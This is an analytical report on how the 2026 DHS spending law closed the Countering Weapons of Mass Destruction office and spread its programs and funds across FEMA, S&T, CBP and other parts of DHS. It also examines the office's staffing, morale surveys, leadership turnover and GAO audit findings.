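One argument for dispersal is that agencies should buy their own equipment. Customs officers know what slows a line of trucks, and an agency is more likely to use detectors it has paid for. This argument works for Customs and Border Protection, which is large enough to employ its own specialists. It is less convincing for the Secret Service, whose share of the 2026 request was less than $2 million. Small buyers would lose the lower prices that the office got by buying in bulk, and would still need advice on which detectors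 worked.

A similar argument holds that research belongs in S&T, among other researchers. The House Committee on Homeland Security was not persuaded in 2015. It judged that DNDO had become very good at research after some early failures, while S&T had had little success turning chemical, biological and explosives research into equipment that people used. The committee blamed S&T's failure to find out what users needed, which is a risk whenever researchers and users work in separate organizations. S&T may have improved in the decade since.

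These arguments support a single office more strongly for nuclear detection than for biological defense. DNDO had already joined research, testing and purchasing for one kind of threat, and breaking that up meant a real loss. The merger never unified biological defense in the same way, so there was less to lose. But nobody had measured much of this. GAO found that DHS had not compared the costs and benefits of its 2015 plan, and the administration made two opposing requests a year apart.

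### Support in Congress

The office had broad support in Congress but was rarely a priority. Committees approved bills to create, renew or strengthen it in 2015, 2022 and 2023, by voice vote or a wide margin, but the bills then stalled. Congress agreed to dismantle the office less than three years after the 12–2 committee vote of June 2023, which had given local officials and contractors reason to expect that it would soon have a firmer legal basis and clearer biological duties.

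The proposals are good evidence of what their sponsors intended and how much backing they had, but poor evidence about the office's work. A bill that dies in committee does not delay BioWatch sampling or cancel a training course. Repeated talk of reorganization may still have driven specialists away, as the House committee feared in 2015, but only staffing records and employees' accounts could establish that.

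## How the 2026 spending law closed the office

Congress closed the office in H.R. 7147, the DHS spending bill for fiscal 2026, which the House first passed in January 2026. The appropriators' explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, dates from about 22 January and includes a table that assigns each of the office's programs to another part of DHS. DHS funding lapsed on 14 February. The Senate passed an amended bill on 27 March, and the House accepted it on 30 April. It became law that day as *Public Law 119–86* (2026).

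The dispute that held up the bill seems to have had little to do with the office. The Congressional Research Service notes that the final law had no money for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or the Border Patrol, and that it left out several provisions on ICE that the House had passed. In the final law, Congress adopted the January statement but cancelled its parts on ICE and border security. It did not change the statement's table for the office, which had shown where each program would go fourteen weeks before the bill passed.

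DHS could have used those weeks as a transition period, but it had no appropriation for almost eleven of them. In its draft report on the next year's bill, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee called this the longest shutdown in history. It counted 122 days without funding in all of fiscal 2026, a third of the year, and wrote that the shutdowns had delayed major projects. When the law passed, five months of the fiscal year remained.

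### Section 513 and the table

In section 513, Congress kept the usual ban on reorganizations under section 872 but made an exception for this office. DHS may use section 872 to "allocate or reallocate" the functions of the office's Assistant Secretary, and any other functions of the office, to other parts of the department. Congress probably named the Assistant Secretary separately because the 2018 act gives many duties to that official rather than to the office as a whole.

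Under the exception, any transfer must be "consistent with" the table in the explanatory statement, so DHS could use it only for the arrangement Congress had chosen. It could not, for example, have relied on the exception to send NBIC to CISA. Congress gave the administration the permission it had asked for but specified where the office's parts would go.

An explanatory statement is ordinarily guidance, which agencies follow because the same committees will decide their budgets the following year. Section 4 of the law gives the January statement the standing of a report agreed between the two chambers, as is normal, but section 513 makes this one table a legal condition of the reorganization. The law also ties some accounts, including the one for the Office of the Secretary, to the amounts in the statement's main funding table.

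DHS had little room to revise the distribution. Under section 503, it had to give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice before shifting funds if the shift cut a program's money or staff by 10 percent or more. It could not shift money into or out of grant programs. Except in emergencies, it could not propose any shift of funds after 15 June, about six weeks after the law passed.

In Section 513, Congress also let the Secretary transfer the office's leftover funds from earlier years to any other DHS appropriation as needed for the reorganization. This made the closure more orderly than an expiry under the 2018 termination clause would have been, because other parts of DHS now had both the authority and the money to take over the office's agreements.

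Congress gave the office no appropriation and gave the money for its programs to other agencies. This left the Secretary no practical alternative to moving the programs, although section 513 doesn't order the Secretary to move anything and neither the exception nor the table abolishes the office.

### Where the programs and the money went

The table below gives the distribution in the Senate Appropriations Committee's document. "Detection architecture" means planning which detectors go where so that they work together as a system. "Technical forensics" means tracing nuclear material to its source.

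| Recipient | Program | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk assessment and detection architecture | 33.182 |
| Office of the Secretary | NBIC | 24.036 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Portal monitor mission support | 4.356 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Portal monitor program | 20.478 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Portal monitor replacement | 13.900 |
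| Customs and Border Protection | International Rail | 1.300 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Handheld isotope identifiers | 0.750 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Portable detectors | 1.290 |
| Transportation Security Administration | Portable detectors | 1.290 |
| Coast Guard | Handheld isotope identifiers | 0.750 |
| Coast Guard | Portable detectors | 1.290 |
| Secret Service | Portable detectors | 1.290 |
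| FEMA | Mission, capability and operational support | 78.995 |
| FEMA | Training, exercises and readiness | 19.559 |
| FEMA | Securing the Cities | 34.465 |
| FEMA | Biological Support Program | 83.657 |
| S&T | Mission support for research and development | 4.353 |
| S&T | Transformational research and development | 26.540 |
| S&T | Technical forensics | 2.000 |
| S&T | Detection capability development | 21.460 |
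| Total | | 374.941 |

The total is about $34 million, or 8 percent, below the $409 million the office received in fiscal 2025, and slightly more than the administration had requested for the same work. Congress therefore closed the office without deeply cutting the funds appropriated for its programs. The recipients had less than these sums left to spend in May, because spending under stopgap laws earlier in a fiscal year normally counts against the full-year amount.

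FEMA received $216.7 million, or 58 percent of the total. The Office of the Secretary received $57.2 million, S&T $54.4 million and Customs and Border Protection $42.1 million. The Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service shared less than $5 million for handheld and portable detectors. Congress gave none of the money to CISA or the Coast Guard's research account, although the administration had wanted them to receive about four-fifths of it.

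The Biological Support Program is almost certainly BioWatch. The administration's request had grouped BioWatch with Securing the Cities and training, and FEMA's grant account lists those two items with "Biological Support" in place of BioWatch. If so, biological defense is now spread across three parts of DHS. FEMA pays for the air samplers, the Office of the Secretary has the center that looks for outbreaks in health data, and S&T researches new detectors.

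Coyle thought some of the moves made sense, including moving the portal monitors and the training courses. FEMA already runs much of the department's training, so moving the office's courses there could save money and make them easier to organize. His reasoning also fits Securing the Cities fairly well, since FEMA gives large sums to state and local governments every year. It is harder to apply to BioWatch, which depends on laboratories and on people who can judge whether a positive result is real.

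FEMA's recent record on grants was also poor. In the same document that gave FEMA the office's grant programs, appropriators complained of an "apparent disregard for the 200-day statutory award mandate" for the previous year's preparedness grants. DHS had held back that money until the last week of fiscal 2025, and states were still waiting for access to it almost four months later. Cities that had dealt with the office on Securing the Cities now had to deal with FEMA.

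Congress added some protection for programs in FEMA's grant account. Section 314 bars FEMA from pausing a grant or training course in that account unless DHS gives the appropriations committees ten business days' notice, except in an emergency. DHS must explain the pause and say how it will make up missed classes. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 312 requires most grant programs in the account to run for three to five years. If that rule covers Securing the Cities, its grants may be formally more secure than the office was in its last years.

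The money also expires at different times. S&T can commit its research funds, including the $50 million that came from the office, until 30 September 2028. NBIC's $24 million is in an account for running costs, and almost all of that account was available only until 30 September 2026. DHS could carry over up to half of any uncommitted balance after notifying Congress. A research agreement with S&T could therefore have secure funding for more than two years, while one with NBIC needed new money within five months.

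### The coordinator and the 90-day briefing

Appropriators recognized that dividing the work among seven recipients would leave nobody in charge of the whole subject. Their statement directs the Secretary to appoint a department-wide lead coordinator for CBRN and explosive threats. The coordinator must belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. DHS is to pay the coordinator from the money for risk assessment and detection architecture, which moved to the department's policy office.

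This official covers a broader subject than the Assistant Secretary did, but has much weaker means of influencing other agencies. The Assistant Secretary controlled a budget of about $400 million and could use it to persuade them. The risk and architecture line is $33.2 million, or 9 percent of the total. The coordinator can tell FEMA that a program needs to change, but cannot offer nearly as much money to pay for the change. The Homeland Security Act also does not set the coordinator's duties, so a future Secretary could downgrade the post more easily.

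The new arrangement has some advantages. A career official can stay in the job through a change of administration, while a new president normally replaces an assistant secretary. The policy office also works with the whole department and has no detector programs of its own to protect. Whether these advantages make up for the loss of rank and money will depend a good deal on how much the Secretary supports the coordinator, which the statement doesn't address.

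Appropriators set no deadline for the appointment, but they required the Secretary to brief the committees within 90 days of enactment, by 29 July 2026, on how DHS would "ensure no degradation" of the office's functions. The committees asked for plans rather than results and did not define degradation. To judge whether BioWatch had become worse, for example, they would have needed figures for its performance before the move, such as how long it took to report a positive sample.

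Outside scrutiny is difficult because DHS was required to give a briefing rather than a report. Section 524 requires DHS to publish most reports it sends to the appropriations committees. A state health department or university that wanted to know the plan for a particular program would probably have to ask DHS or a committee member's staff.

The long delay in passing the bill also weakened some of its oversight. Appropriators had asked for a briefing on security planning for the 2026 World Cup, also within 90 days of enactment. If the bill had become law in January, the briefing would have been due well before the tournament, but the actual deadline fell ten days after the final. The office's programs, several of which helped host cities prepare, were transferred about six weeks before the opening match.

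### Implementation after 30 April

DHS began moving people quickly. By mid-May Diana Tucker, who had managed the office's training program, had announced on LinkedIn that her group was now part of FEMA. Coyle saw her post, traced the change to the spending law and reported on 19 May that the office no longer existed. The speed is a little surprising because in 2017 DHS notified Congress of the merger and waited sixty days before carrying it out. In 2026 it may have given notice while the bill was still pending, or decided that the law was sufficient notice.

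Tucker's account covers only one group, which was probably among the easier ones to move because Congress had named FEMA as the recipient and FEMA already had a training organization. Research programs and large equipment contracts usually take longer, because the new owner has to take over contracts, laboratories and test data as well as staff. Her post is therefore good evidence that the closure had taken effect by May, but weaker evidence that all the programs were working normally under their new owners.

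In June the House Appropriations Committee also treated the closure as complete. It referred to the "former" office and proposed that the department's chief financial officer brief it on any further savings from the dissolution. In January appropriators had wanted to know how DHS would keep the work from getting worse. Savings would show little about that, because DHS could achieve them simply by leaving posts empty.

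### The 2018 act is still in force

Congress changed where the money went but did not rewrite the 2018 act, so the US Code still describes an office under an Assistant Secretary. Coyle wanted Congress to rewrite the act, and also to say what it expected DHS to achieve or at least hold hearings on whether DHS was carrying out the reorganization properly.

The mismatch need not stop the programs. The 2018 act still assigns Securing the Cities and NBIC to the Assistant Secretary, but section 513 allows the Secretary to give that official's functions to someone else. A FEMA official can therefore presumably run Securing the Cities legally. Without that provision, the program's grant recipients might have had reason to worry about who had authority to sign their grants.

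Other parts of the 2018 act are harder to apply to the new structure. The act requires DHS to consult Congress before changing the structure of Securing the Cities, and moving the program to another agency is arguably such a change. It also isn't clear who should write the annual report on the Assistant Secretary's coordination with S&T, or what it should cover, now that S&T does the research and there is no Assistant Secretary.

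Federal budget files still listed the office's accounts in mid-2026, but this does not mean that part of the office survived. The Treasury keeps an account open after a program ends so that the government can pay bills on contracts it has already signed, and section 513 was written on the assumption that the office had money left for such bills. Federal spending data could therefore show payments under the office's name after it closed.

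The old statute could make reviving the office slightly easier, since Congress would not have to design it again. But restoring the office's appropriation would not be enough. Congress would also have to replace the act's termination date, which has passed, and take programs back from agencies that would by then have budgets and staff for them.

### The plans for fiscal 2027

If Congress had agreed to the administration's fiscal 2027 request to put most of the office's former work in CISA, employees who moved to FEMA in May could have moved again as early as October.

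The House Appropriations Committee rejected the transfer of authority, money and staff, and kept the recipients that Congress had chosen in the 2026 law. It gave no reason for the rejection there, but elsewhere in its report it complained that CISA had failed to spend all its money and had moved funds and staff to activities that Congress had not intended. Members may have been reluctant to give the agency several hundred million dollars of additional work.

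The committee's figures suggest that the administration's request for CISA included about $325 million for the office's programs. The committee's budget for CISA was $134.8 million below the request, but $190.3 million above it when those programs were excluded. In the 2026 law, Congress gave the Office of the Secretary, FEMA and S&T $328 million for similar work. The administration was therefore proposing to move the programs again, but probably not to cut them by much.

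The committee treated some of the recipients better than the administration had. It rejected a further reduction in FEMA's staff and wrote that earlier cuts appeared to have been "haphazardly implemented". It also recommended $431 million for S&T's research account, $90 million more than the request. It recommended reducing the budget for the running costs of the Office of the Secretary, which now include NBIC and the coordinator, from $316 million in fiscal 2026 to $290 million. This would not necessarily have reduced NBIC's funding, because the account pays for many other things.

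The committee also kept an exception for the former office in its version of section 513. DHS would have little use for the exception if it had finished moving everything by October, so the committee may have expected some transfers to continue into the new fiscal year. It may also have just carried the wording forward. Either way, DHS would have kept some legal room to rearrange the programs.

The most detailed instructions concern biological detection. The committee recommended $50 million for S&T to keep developing next-generation detectors. It criticized BioWatch for taking too long to detect an attack, covering too few pathogens and costing too much to run. It told S&T to ask state and local agencies what they needed and companies and universities what they already had. The committee wanted S&T to look for products that were almost ready and easy to deploy, and not to try for now to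 build a single device that detects every hazard. It also suggested that S&T consider AI methods for identifying biological threats.

These are one House committee's views in a draft report, and DHS would have to follow them only if Congress adopted them in a final law and statement. But they suggest how the House expected the divided system to work. FEMA would keep paying for BioWatch while S&T developed its replacement, and the two would have to agree on when a new detector was good enough to use. The office's head could have settled that question under the old structure, but now the coordinator would have to persuade both agencies, or the Secretary would have to decide.

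## Headcounts, surveys and staff accounts

The office lost nearly a third of its employees between September 2025 and March 2026, before Congress passed the law that closed it, according to personnel records that the Congressional Research Service compiled in June 2026. The records include the office's size for each year, but not what its employees knew or why they left.

### Staff numbers

The table compares the federal civilians working for the office at the end of each fiscal year with the positions in its budget.

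| End of fiscal year | Employees | Funded positions | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (DNDO) | 119 | 137 | 87% |
| 2017 (DNDO) | 136 | 146 | 93% |
| 2018 (DNDO) | 136 | 261 | Not comparable |
| 2019 | 198 | 248 | 80% |
| 2020 | 234 | 248 | 94% |
| 2021 | 246 | 287 | 86% |
| 2022 | 249 | 309 | 81% |
| 2023 | 229 | 269 | 85% |
| 2024 | 223 | 286 | 78% |
| 2025 | 200 | 286 | 70% |
| March 2026 | 137 | Not available | Not available |

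The employee counts before fiscal 2019 cover DNDO alone, so the increase from 136 to 198 probably came more from adding OHA's staff to the count than from new hiring. The office grew to 249 employees in 2022 and shrank by 20 the next year, when its funded positions also fell by 40. The most likely reason is that the chief medical officer's staff had moved to the Office of Health Security. After the merger, the office came close to filling all its positions only in 2020, and by September 2025 three in ten were vacant.

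Officials and journalists tended to give higher totals than the civilian records. Callahan gave a figure of about 240 employees in the autumn of 2023, when the records show 229. Talking Points Memo gave just over 250 for 2025, which is higher than any year-end count. Part of the difference may be military staff, whom the civilian records leave out. Federal News Network's *How one DHS office is trying to bounce back amid low morale* mentions 12 service members assigned to the office in mid-2024, but 250 looks somewhat high even with them included.

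The records also leave out contractors, who outnumbered the employees. Government Executive reported 400 contractors in October 2023. Talking Points Memo put the number at "about twice" the federal staff, which implies roughly 500 in 2025. Both figures are too rough to show that the number of contractors grew.

Many state and local agencies dealt with the office mainly through contractors. Sherman and Bawden (2022), in *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, testimony to a Senate committee, reported that local officials spoke highly of BioWatch's regional coordinators, all of them contractors. Officials in two of the five BioWatch discussion groups said they never heard from headquarters. The arrangement worked less well in Securing the Cities. According to GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), local officials who complained about contractors' conduct had to take their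 questions to the same contractors. The office blamed its slow response partly on the program's lack of a federal manager from March to July 2021. A city could therefore lose its main contact, or struggle to get an answer, without any visible change in the headcount.

### The 2019 investigation

The most detailed account of what happened inside the office after the merger is the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (July 2019). The newspaper interviewed more than 30 current and former employees and contractors. It found that more than 100 scientists and policy experts on radiological and nuclear threats had moved to other duties or left for jobs outside their field, and it described similar turmoil among the biological specialists.

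DNDO had 136 employees at the end of both fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2018, so the totals alone don't show that anything had happened. The 100 specialists would have made up most of DNDO's staff if they were all federal employees, so the newspaper's count probably includes contractors or people on loan from other agencies.

Several units shrank or closed. The National Technical Nuclear Forensics Center, which worked on tracing nuclear material to its source, went from about 14 positions to three and lost its leaders. James McDonnell, the office's head, disbanded the division that worked with foreign governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and eliminated a post at IAEA headquarters. An IAEA official said that joint work had almost stopped. The office also cut back a "red team" that tested local defenses with mock attacks. Another unit, which had helped run up to 20 exercises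 a year with state and local authorities, took part in fewer than 10 in 2018.

Discontent surfaced at a staff meeting on 18 December 2018, the day the Senate passed the office's founding act. A supervisor asked Secretary Nielsen to intervene, while McDonnell sat silently. Nielsen's office then had a personnel official, Sharon Wong, interview current and recent staff about the workplace. Wong delivered her findings in early May 2019, after Nielsen had resigned, but DHS had not published them when the article appeared.

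People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, and many of these sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation or losing a security clearance. Their most serious charge, that managers moved specialists out of their fields as punishment for objecting, rests on such interviews. Other findings have better support. The exercise figures came from internal DHS documents, and congressional budget experts found that $162.2 million, about 40 percent of the office's money for the previous year, went unspent. Staff blamed this on departures and indecision about priorities.

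McDonnell declined to be interviewed. In a three-sentence statement, DHS said it had "realigned or restructured" some programs to address threats better and remove duplication. Some of the changes look like deliberate policy. McDonnell wanted mobile detection teams, which had gone out 70 or more times a year at the request of states and cities, to work mainly with Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard. A new head is entitled to make such a choice, although both agencies already had their own detection equipment. Leaving two-fifths of the budget unspent is harder to explain as policy.

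In the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security’s cuts in counterterrorism programs assailed* (2019), John Roth, a former DHS inspector general, blamed the trouble on turmoil at the top of the department. He said so many senior posts were vacant that officials could do what they wanted without accountability. Representative Adam Schiff, who had sponsored the 2010 law on the forensics center, said he would consider legislation to stop the diversion of funds.

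The leaders of both homeland security committees, two Democrats and two Republicans, then wrote to DHS that the office "may be struggling with its mission". HSToday's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* reproduces part of the letter on a page dated February 2026, but the letter is from 2019. In it, the leaders call the newspaper's reporting recent, and Ron Johnson and Bennie Thompson signed as chairmen of the Senate and House committees, posts they both held then. The concern crossed party lines, but the leaders relied on the newspaper and a GAO report, so the letter adds no independent evidence about the staff.

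McDonnell resigned in the second half of 2019. Department sources said that Kevin McAleenan, then Acting Secretary, had asked him to go, according to HSToday's *CWMD Office Appointee Who Downsized Counterterrorism Efforts Will Resign*.

Years after the merger, state and local officials told GAO that they heard less from the office and met their counterparts in other cities less often, partly because their main contacts at DNDO and OHA had since left.

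### Morale surveys

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) uses its annual Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey to calculate an engagement index, which measures working conditions that tend to make people committed to their jobs. In 2019 the countering-WMD office scored 37.6, the lowest of the 15 DHS components that GAO listed. Customs and Border Protection had the second-lowest score, 57.1. S&T and FEMA, which later took over much of the countering-WMD office's work, both scored about 66.

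The Best Places to Work ranking uses the same survey but a different calculation. The Partnership for Public Service's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the office's page in the ranking, explains that the score combines three questions: whether employees would recommend their organization, whether they are satisfied with their job, and whether they are satisfied with the organization. Answers that better predict an intention to stay count for more. The ranking compares "subcomponents", the bureaus and offices inside larger departments.

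| Survey year | Rank | Units ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 (DNDO) | 11 | Not given |
| 2018 | 415 | 415 |
| 2019 | 403 | 403 |
| 2020 | 403 | 411 |
| 2022 | 430 | 432 |
| 2023 | 457 | 459 |
| 2024 | 267 | 273 (small units only) |

The fall from 11th place to last is strong evidence that something went badly wrong around the time of the merger, at least for the nuclear staff. The ranks since then are less informative. The office's score rose seven points in 2023, from 39.4 in 2022, but it still ranked above only two units because scores rose across the government. The 2024 rank is among a smaller group, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

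Response rates were good for a survey of this kind. In 2019, 124 of the 150 employees who received the questionnaire completed it (83 percent), as did 119 of 174 in 2020 (68 percent). But the office had 198 employees in September 2019 and 234 a year later, so roughly a quarter of the staff did not receive a questionnaire each year, perhaps because they had joined too recently. The survey also excluded contractors and anyone who had already left.

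The 2019 survey is still a useful check on the Los Angeles Times investigation. The survey closed on 5 July, before the article was published, so the coverage could not have influenced the answers. Only 14 percent of respondents had a high level of respect for senior leaders, and 28 percent thought the office was accomplishing its mission. The newspaper's sources may have been angrier than their colleagues, but their low opinion of the leadership was common. Employees thought much better of their immediate supervisors, and 66 percent said their supervisor supported work-life balance.

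Answers improved sharply in 2020, about a year after McDonnell left. The share who said senior leaders motivated the workforce rose from 13 to 48 percent, and satisfaction with information from management rose from 14 to 60 percent. The lower response rate in 2020 cannot account for all of this. Even if everyone who ignored the 2020 survey would have rated leaders poorly on motivation, and everyone who ignored the 2019 survey would have rated them well, the favorable share would still have risen, from about 28 to 33 percent. The survey can't distinguish people changing their minds from unhappy people leaving and new hires taking their places.

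GAO's interviews partly explain the original collapse. DNDO's staff had worked with physicists and police to detect weapons, while OHA's had worked with public health officials to prepare for attacks. Some employees did not see how the two missions fit together. Former OHA employees said that DNDO's leaders had largely absorbed them and that they could not pass on what had worked in their old office. They also complained that managers had imposed the reorganization.

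The recovery did not last. Gary Rasicot, then the acting head, told Federal News Network in mid-2023 that two events had hurt morale in 2022. The office had moved from downtown to the St. Elizabeths campus in southeast Washington, and staff worried about losing remote work. He called the chief medical officer's departure "another source of angst". Both explanations are plausible, but the office's lowest scores that year were for empowerment and senior leaders, who included Rasicot. He admitted there was a disconnect between senior leaders and staff.

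### The heads of the office

Employees also told GAO that frequent leadership changes confused them because each new head had a different idea of what the office was for.

| Head | Status | In charge | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|---|
| James McDonnell | Assistant Secretary from May 2018 | December 2017 to second half of 2019 | 20–24 |
| Gary Rasicot, first term | Probably acting | After McDonnell | 13–17 with the next head |
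| One other head | Uncertain | Until January 2021 | See above |
| Gary Rasicot, second term | Acting | January 2021 to August 2023 | 31 |
| Mary Ellen Callahan | Assistant Secretary | August 2023 to January 2025 | 17 |
| David Richardson | Assistant Secretary | January to November 2025 | 10 |

The two entries after McDonnell follow from GAO's count of three assistant secretaries between December 2018 and April 2022, one of whom served two separate terms. The one who served twice must be Rasicot, whom HSToday lists among the acting leaders of January 2021. Mayorkas (2023) announced Callahan's appointment on 10 July 2023 in *Message from Secretary Mayorkas on CWMD Transitions*, and she took over the next month.

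Just over 95 months passed between the merger and Richardson's resignation on 17 November 2025. Assuming no gaps between them, the six terms in that period averaged 16 months. Rasicot served two of them, so the five people who led the office averaged 19 months each. An acting head served the longest single term. The shortest terms probably fell between McDonnell's resignation and January 2021, when two people led the office in less than a year and a half.

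Richardson ran FEMA while he headed the office. A copy of his DHS biography, *David Richardson*, dates his appointment to the office to January 2025. In May Kristi Noem, then the Secretary, made him temporary head of FEMA after firing its acting head. *Acting FEMA Administrator David Richardson resigns* (Barr, 2025) reported that he was in charge of both, although FEMA's *David Richardson* describes him as "previously appointed" to the office, which could mean that he had given up that job. For about six months, during the hurricane season, the office shared its head with an agency more than a hundred times its size.

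It isn't entirely clear when Richardson stopped leading the office. Lippman and Frank (2025), in *Acting FEMA chief out after short, troubled tenure*, read the DHS statement on his resignation as covering both jobs, and Richardson spoke of returning to other opportunities. The Associated Press (2025) asked DHS whether he would stay at the office and got no answer. DHS announced that Karen Evans would take over at FEMA, but its statement, as reported, named nobody to run the office.

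### The 2023 deadline

In October 2023, two months before the office was due to expire by law, Callahan held what she called an "emotionally fraught" town hall. She told Government Executive that her staff were anxious and had a "sword of Damocles hanging over their head". The extra turnover was then mostly among contractors, who were choosing other projects rather than waiting to see whether Congress would act. Callahan expected to lose more people as December approached.

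On 20 March 2024, two days before the last stopgap was due to expire, a House subcommittee heard that 24 of the office's roughly 240 employees had left between October and February. Federal News Network reported that they had more than 300 years of experience between them, an average of over 12 years each. The office was only six years old, so most of that experience came from its predecessors or from similar work elsewhere.

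Callahan was asking Congress for a long or permanent renewal, which gave her a reason to stress the link between the deadline and the departures. She gave no figure for normal turnover, and some of the 24 would presumably have left anyway. Still, losing a tenth of the staff in five months amounts to about a quarter a year, and the contractors had begun leaving before the original deadline. She also argued that a two-year extension would deter recruits, who would face the same threat two years later. Officials in Boston and New York, who were preparing for the 2026 World Cup, had also asked her about the termination.

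By the summer of 2024 the office had hired about 30 people, ten of them at a DHS job fair. The year-end records show a net loss of only six employees between September 2023 and September 2024. In a headcount, however, a new recruit offsets the loss of a specialist with 12 years' experience. This is a serious weakness in the measure for a program that depends on a few people who know how to judge a positive air sample or identify an isotope.

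Callahan described the threat by then as "muted" and said the office's authorization was "tethered to appropriations". Her wording suggests that DHS considered the office legally secure as long as Congress kept funding it. She held a town hall every two weeks, opened weekly office hours and planned two-week exchanges so that, for example, chemists could learn what the physicists did. She hoped to fill nearly every position by the end of the year; 22 percent were still empty in September.

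The rankings add little evidence about the effect of the deadline, because OPM ran the 2023 survey in the first half of the year, before the town hall and the departures. Employees did rate their supervisors lower in that survey than they had before, which Callahan attributed to a few managers who had since left.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Callahan led the office until she left with the Biden administration on 20 January 2025. That April she published an opinion article in The Hill, *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. She knew the staff well, but she was also defending her former organization.

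The office's staff fell by 39 percent from September 2024 to March 2026. It shrank by 23 employees in the first year and by another 63 in the next six months. During that time, DOGE reportedly prepared to shut the office, the administration asked Congress for a budget with no positions for it, and its head took on a second job and then resigned. Any of these could have persuaded people to leave, but the records do not show their reasons, or how many left government and how many found posts elsewhere in DHS before the formal transfers began.

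Other parts of the department were also shrinking. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the office lost 32 percent of its staff, the largest share of any DHS component in the Congressional Research Service's table, but CISA lost 28 percent. The department's total fell by only 1 percent because Immigration and Customs Enforcement grew by almost a third. Part of the office's decline therefore probably came from a wider shift of staff toward immigration enforcement and would have happened even without a plan to close the office.

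The two agencies that took over most of its programs were losing staff at the same time. FEMA's staff fell by 12 percent in those six months, and S&T's fell from 519 employees to 402. The administration's fiscal 2027 request would fund 408 positions at S&T, compared with 573 in fiscal 2025.

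## What auditors found

The best evidence on whether programs such as BioWatch got worse comes from GAO and the DHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, because staffing records and surveys cover only how the office's employees fared. The watchdogs' reports document some damage after the merger, mostly to planning and to relations with cities, but many of the most serious problems predated the office.

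### GAO's review of the merger plan

In 2016 GAO compared DHS's documents on the planned merger with questions it had drawn from earlier government consolidations. The first five rows of the table come from that review. The last three rows cover practices for carrying out a merger, which GAO recommended in 2016 and checked after the merger.

| Practice | What DHS did |
|---|---|
| Set goals for the merger | Set eight for the first two years |
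| Identify the problems it should solve | Did so, including the lack of a clear contact point for other agencies |
| Assess the problems it could cause | Did so only in part |
| Compare costs and benefits | Did not |
| Consult people outside DHS | Did little |
| Involve employees | Required all staff to join a working group; there were at least 17 |
| Appoint a team to run the merger | Formed a leadership team in January 2018 |
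| Plan communication with staff | Wrote a strategy early in the process |

GAO recommended that DHS do the missing analysis before going ahead with the merger. DHS refused, writing in November 2016 that the work would be "duplicative, unnecessary, and potentially disruptive". DHS carried out the merger thirteen months later, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

DHS accepted GAO's advice on how to run a merger. In its October 2017 notice to Congress, it promised to consult GAO's list, according to GAO testimony that December, and GAO later marked this recommendation as implemented. But GAO based that judgment on the office's own documents, while former OHA employees described a reorganization run from the top. In the 2019 survey, only 20 percent of respondents were satisfied with their involvement in decisions that affected their work. The leadership team did not start work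 until a month after the merger took effect.

### Securing the Cities

For GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), auditors visited all five metropolitan areas then in the Securing the Cities program. They wanted to know whether DHS tracked the areas' spending and performance, whether the areas could maintain their equipment once federal money ran out, and how the office planned to change the program. They worked from November 2017 to May 2019, so the audit spanned the merger.

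The office did not know how much the cities had spent on particular purchases. At GAO's request, it asked them and found that they had spent $144.8 million by the end of June 2018, about two-thirds of it on detection equipment. DHS had audited only two of the five areas, using small samples of purchases. Four areas said they had held 231 drills and exercises but submitted only five reports on how these had gone. The New York area, which spent about three-quarters of the money, sent its first draft plan for maintaining its capabilities nearly eight years after it began receiving funds.

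DNDO, which ran the program for its first decade, was responsible for most of those failures, but GAO also found newer ones. In 2018 the office's managers told cities they were considering extending the program to much larger regions and buying the equipment centrally, but they had no written plan and no study to justify the changes. The managers told GAO that the uncertainty reflected "a program under transition within an agency under transition".

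This uncertainty caused problems for the cities. The Washington area lost an expected fifth year of funding and could buy only about 90 percent of the equipment it had planned to buy. Chicago had bought detectors but had nobody to train its officers, because the company that had trained other cities was leaving the program and the office had not replaced it. Several city officials said they had heard less from the office since 2017 and blamed the reorganization.

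The office had carried out all four of GAO's recommendations by October 2021. It began checking spending every quarter and agreed to pay for maintaining the cities' equipment. The program also grew from five areas to 13.

The implementation plan required by the 2018 act was due by December 2019 but came out in June 2021. The office assessed its results in August 2022, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Sherman, 2024), testimony to a House subcommittee. GAO published its own review on 20 March 2024, three months after the office's original expiry date.

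By then GAO viewed the program fairly favorably. The office's method for assessing the cities generally followed eight of 13 recommended practices and partly followed the other five. GAO still found that the office had not clearly told the cities how it would measure their performance, and made five new recommendations.

### Nuclear detection after the merger

In its April 2022 audit, GAO looked at whether the office had kept up the work of DNDO and OHA. It reviewed plans and earlier audits, interviewed officials at the office and four other federal bodies, and held 12 discussion groups with state and local officials. Most of these groups were satisfied with the equipment and training they received, though the groups were not a representative sample. The office also bought more than 38,000 personal radiation detectors for federal agencies between 2019 and 2021.

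The clearest loss was DNDO's analysis of gaps in the country's nuclear detection. Officials at the Defense Department and Customs and Border Protection said that no other agency did this analysis and that it helped them decide where to focus. The office's earlier leaders had stopped it because they thought DNDO's existing studies were good enough.

DHS agreed in 2022 to GAO's recommendation on restoring the analysis. According to GAO, the office did not complete a procedure for doing it every year until July 2025, two months after the administration had asked Congress to dismantle the office. It carried out the other three recommendations sooner.

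The same audit covered the replacement of portal monitors, whose problems had less to do with the merger. In 2016 DNDO planned to install 150 to 250 new monitors by the end of fiscal 2020, but by February 2022 the office expected to finish in early 2024. Harmless cargo such as tile or fertilizer sets off nuisance alarms, which DHS had hoped the new machines would cut by up to 99 percent. Instead, the two agencies agreed to accept nearly twice the nuisance alarm rate of the existing machines. Customs officials estimated that this would add 30 to 40 minutes of scanning per monitor each day.

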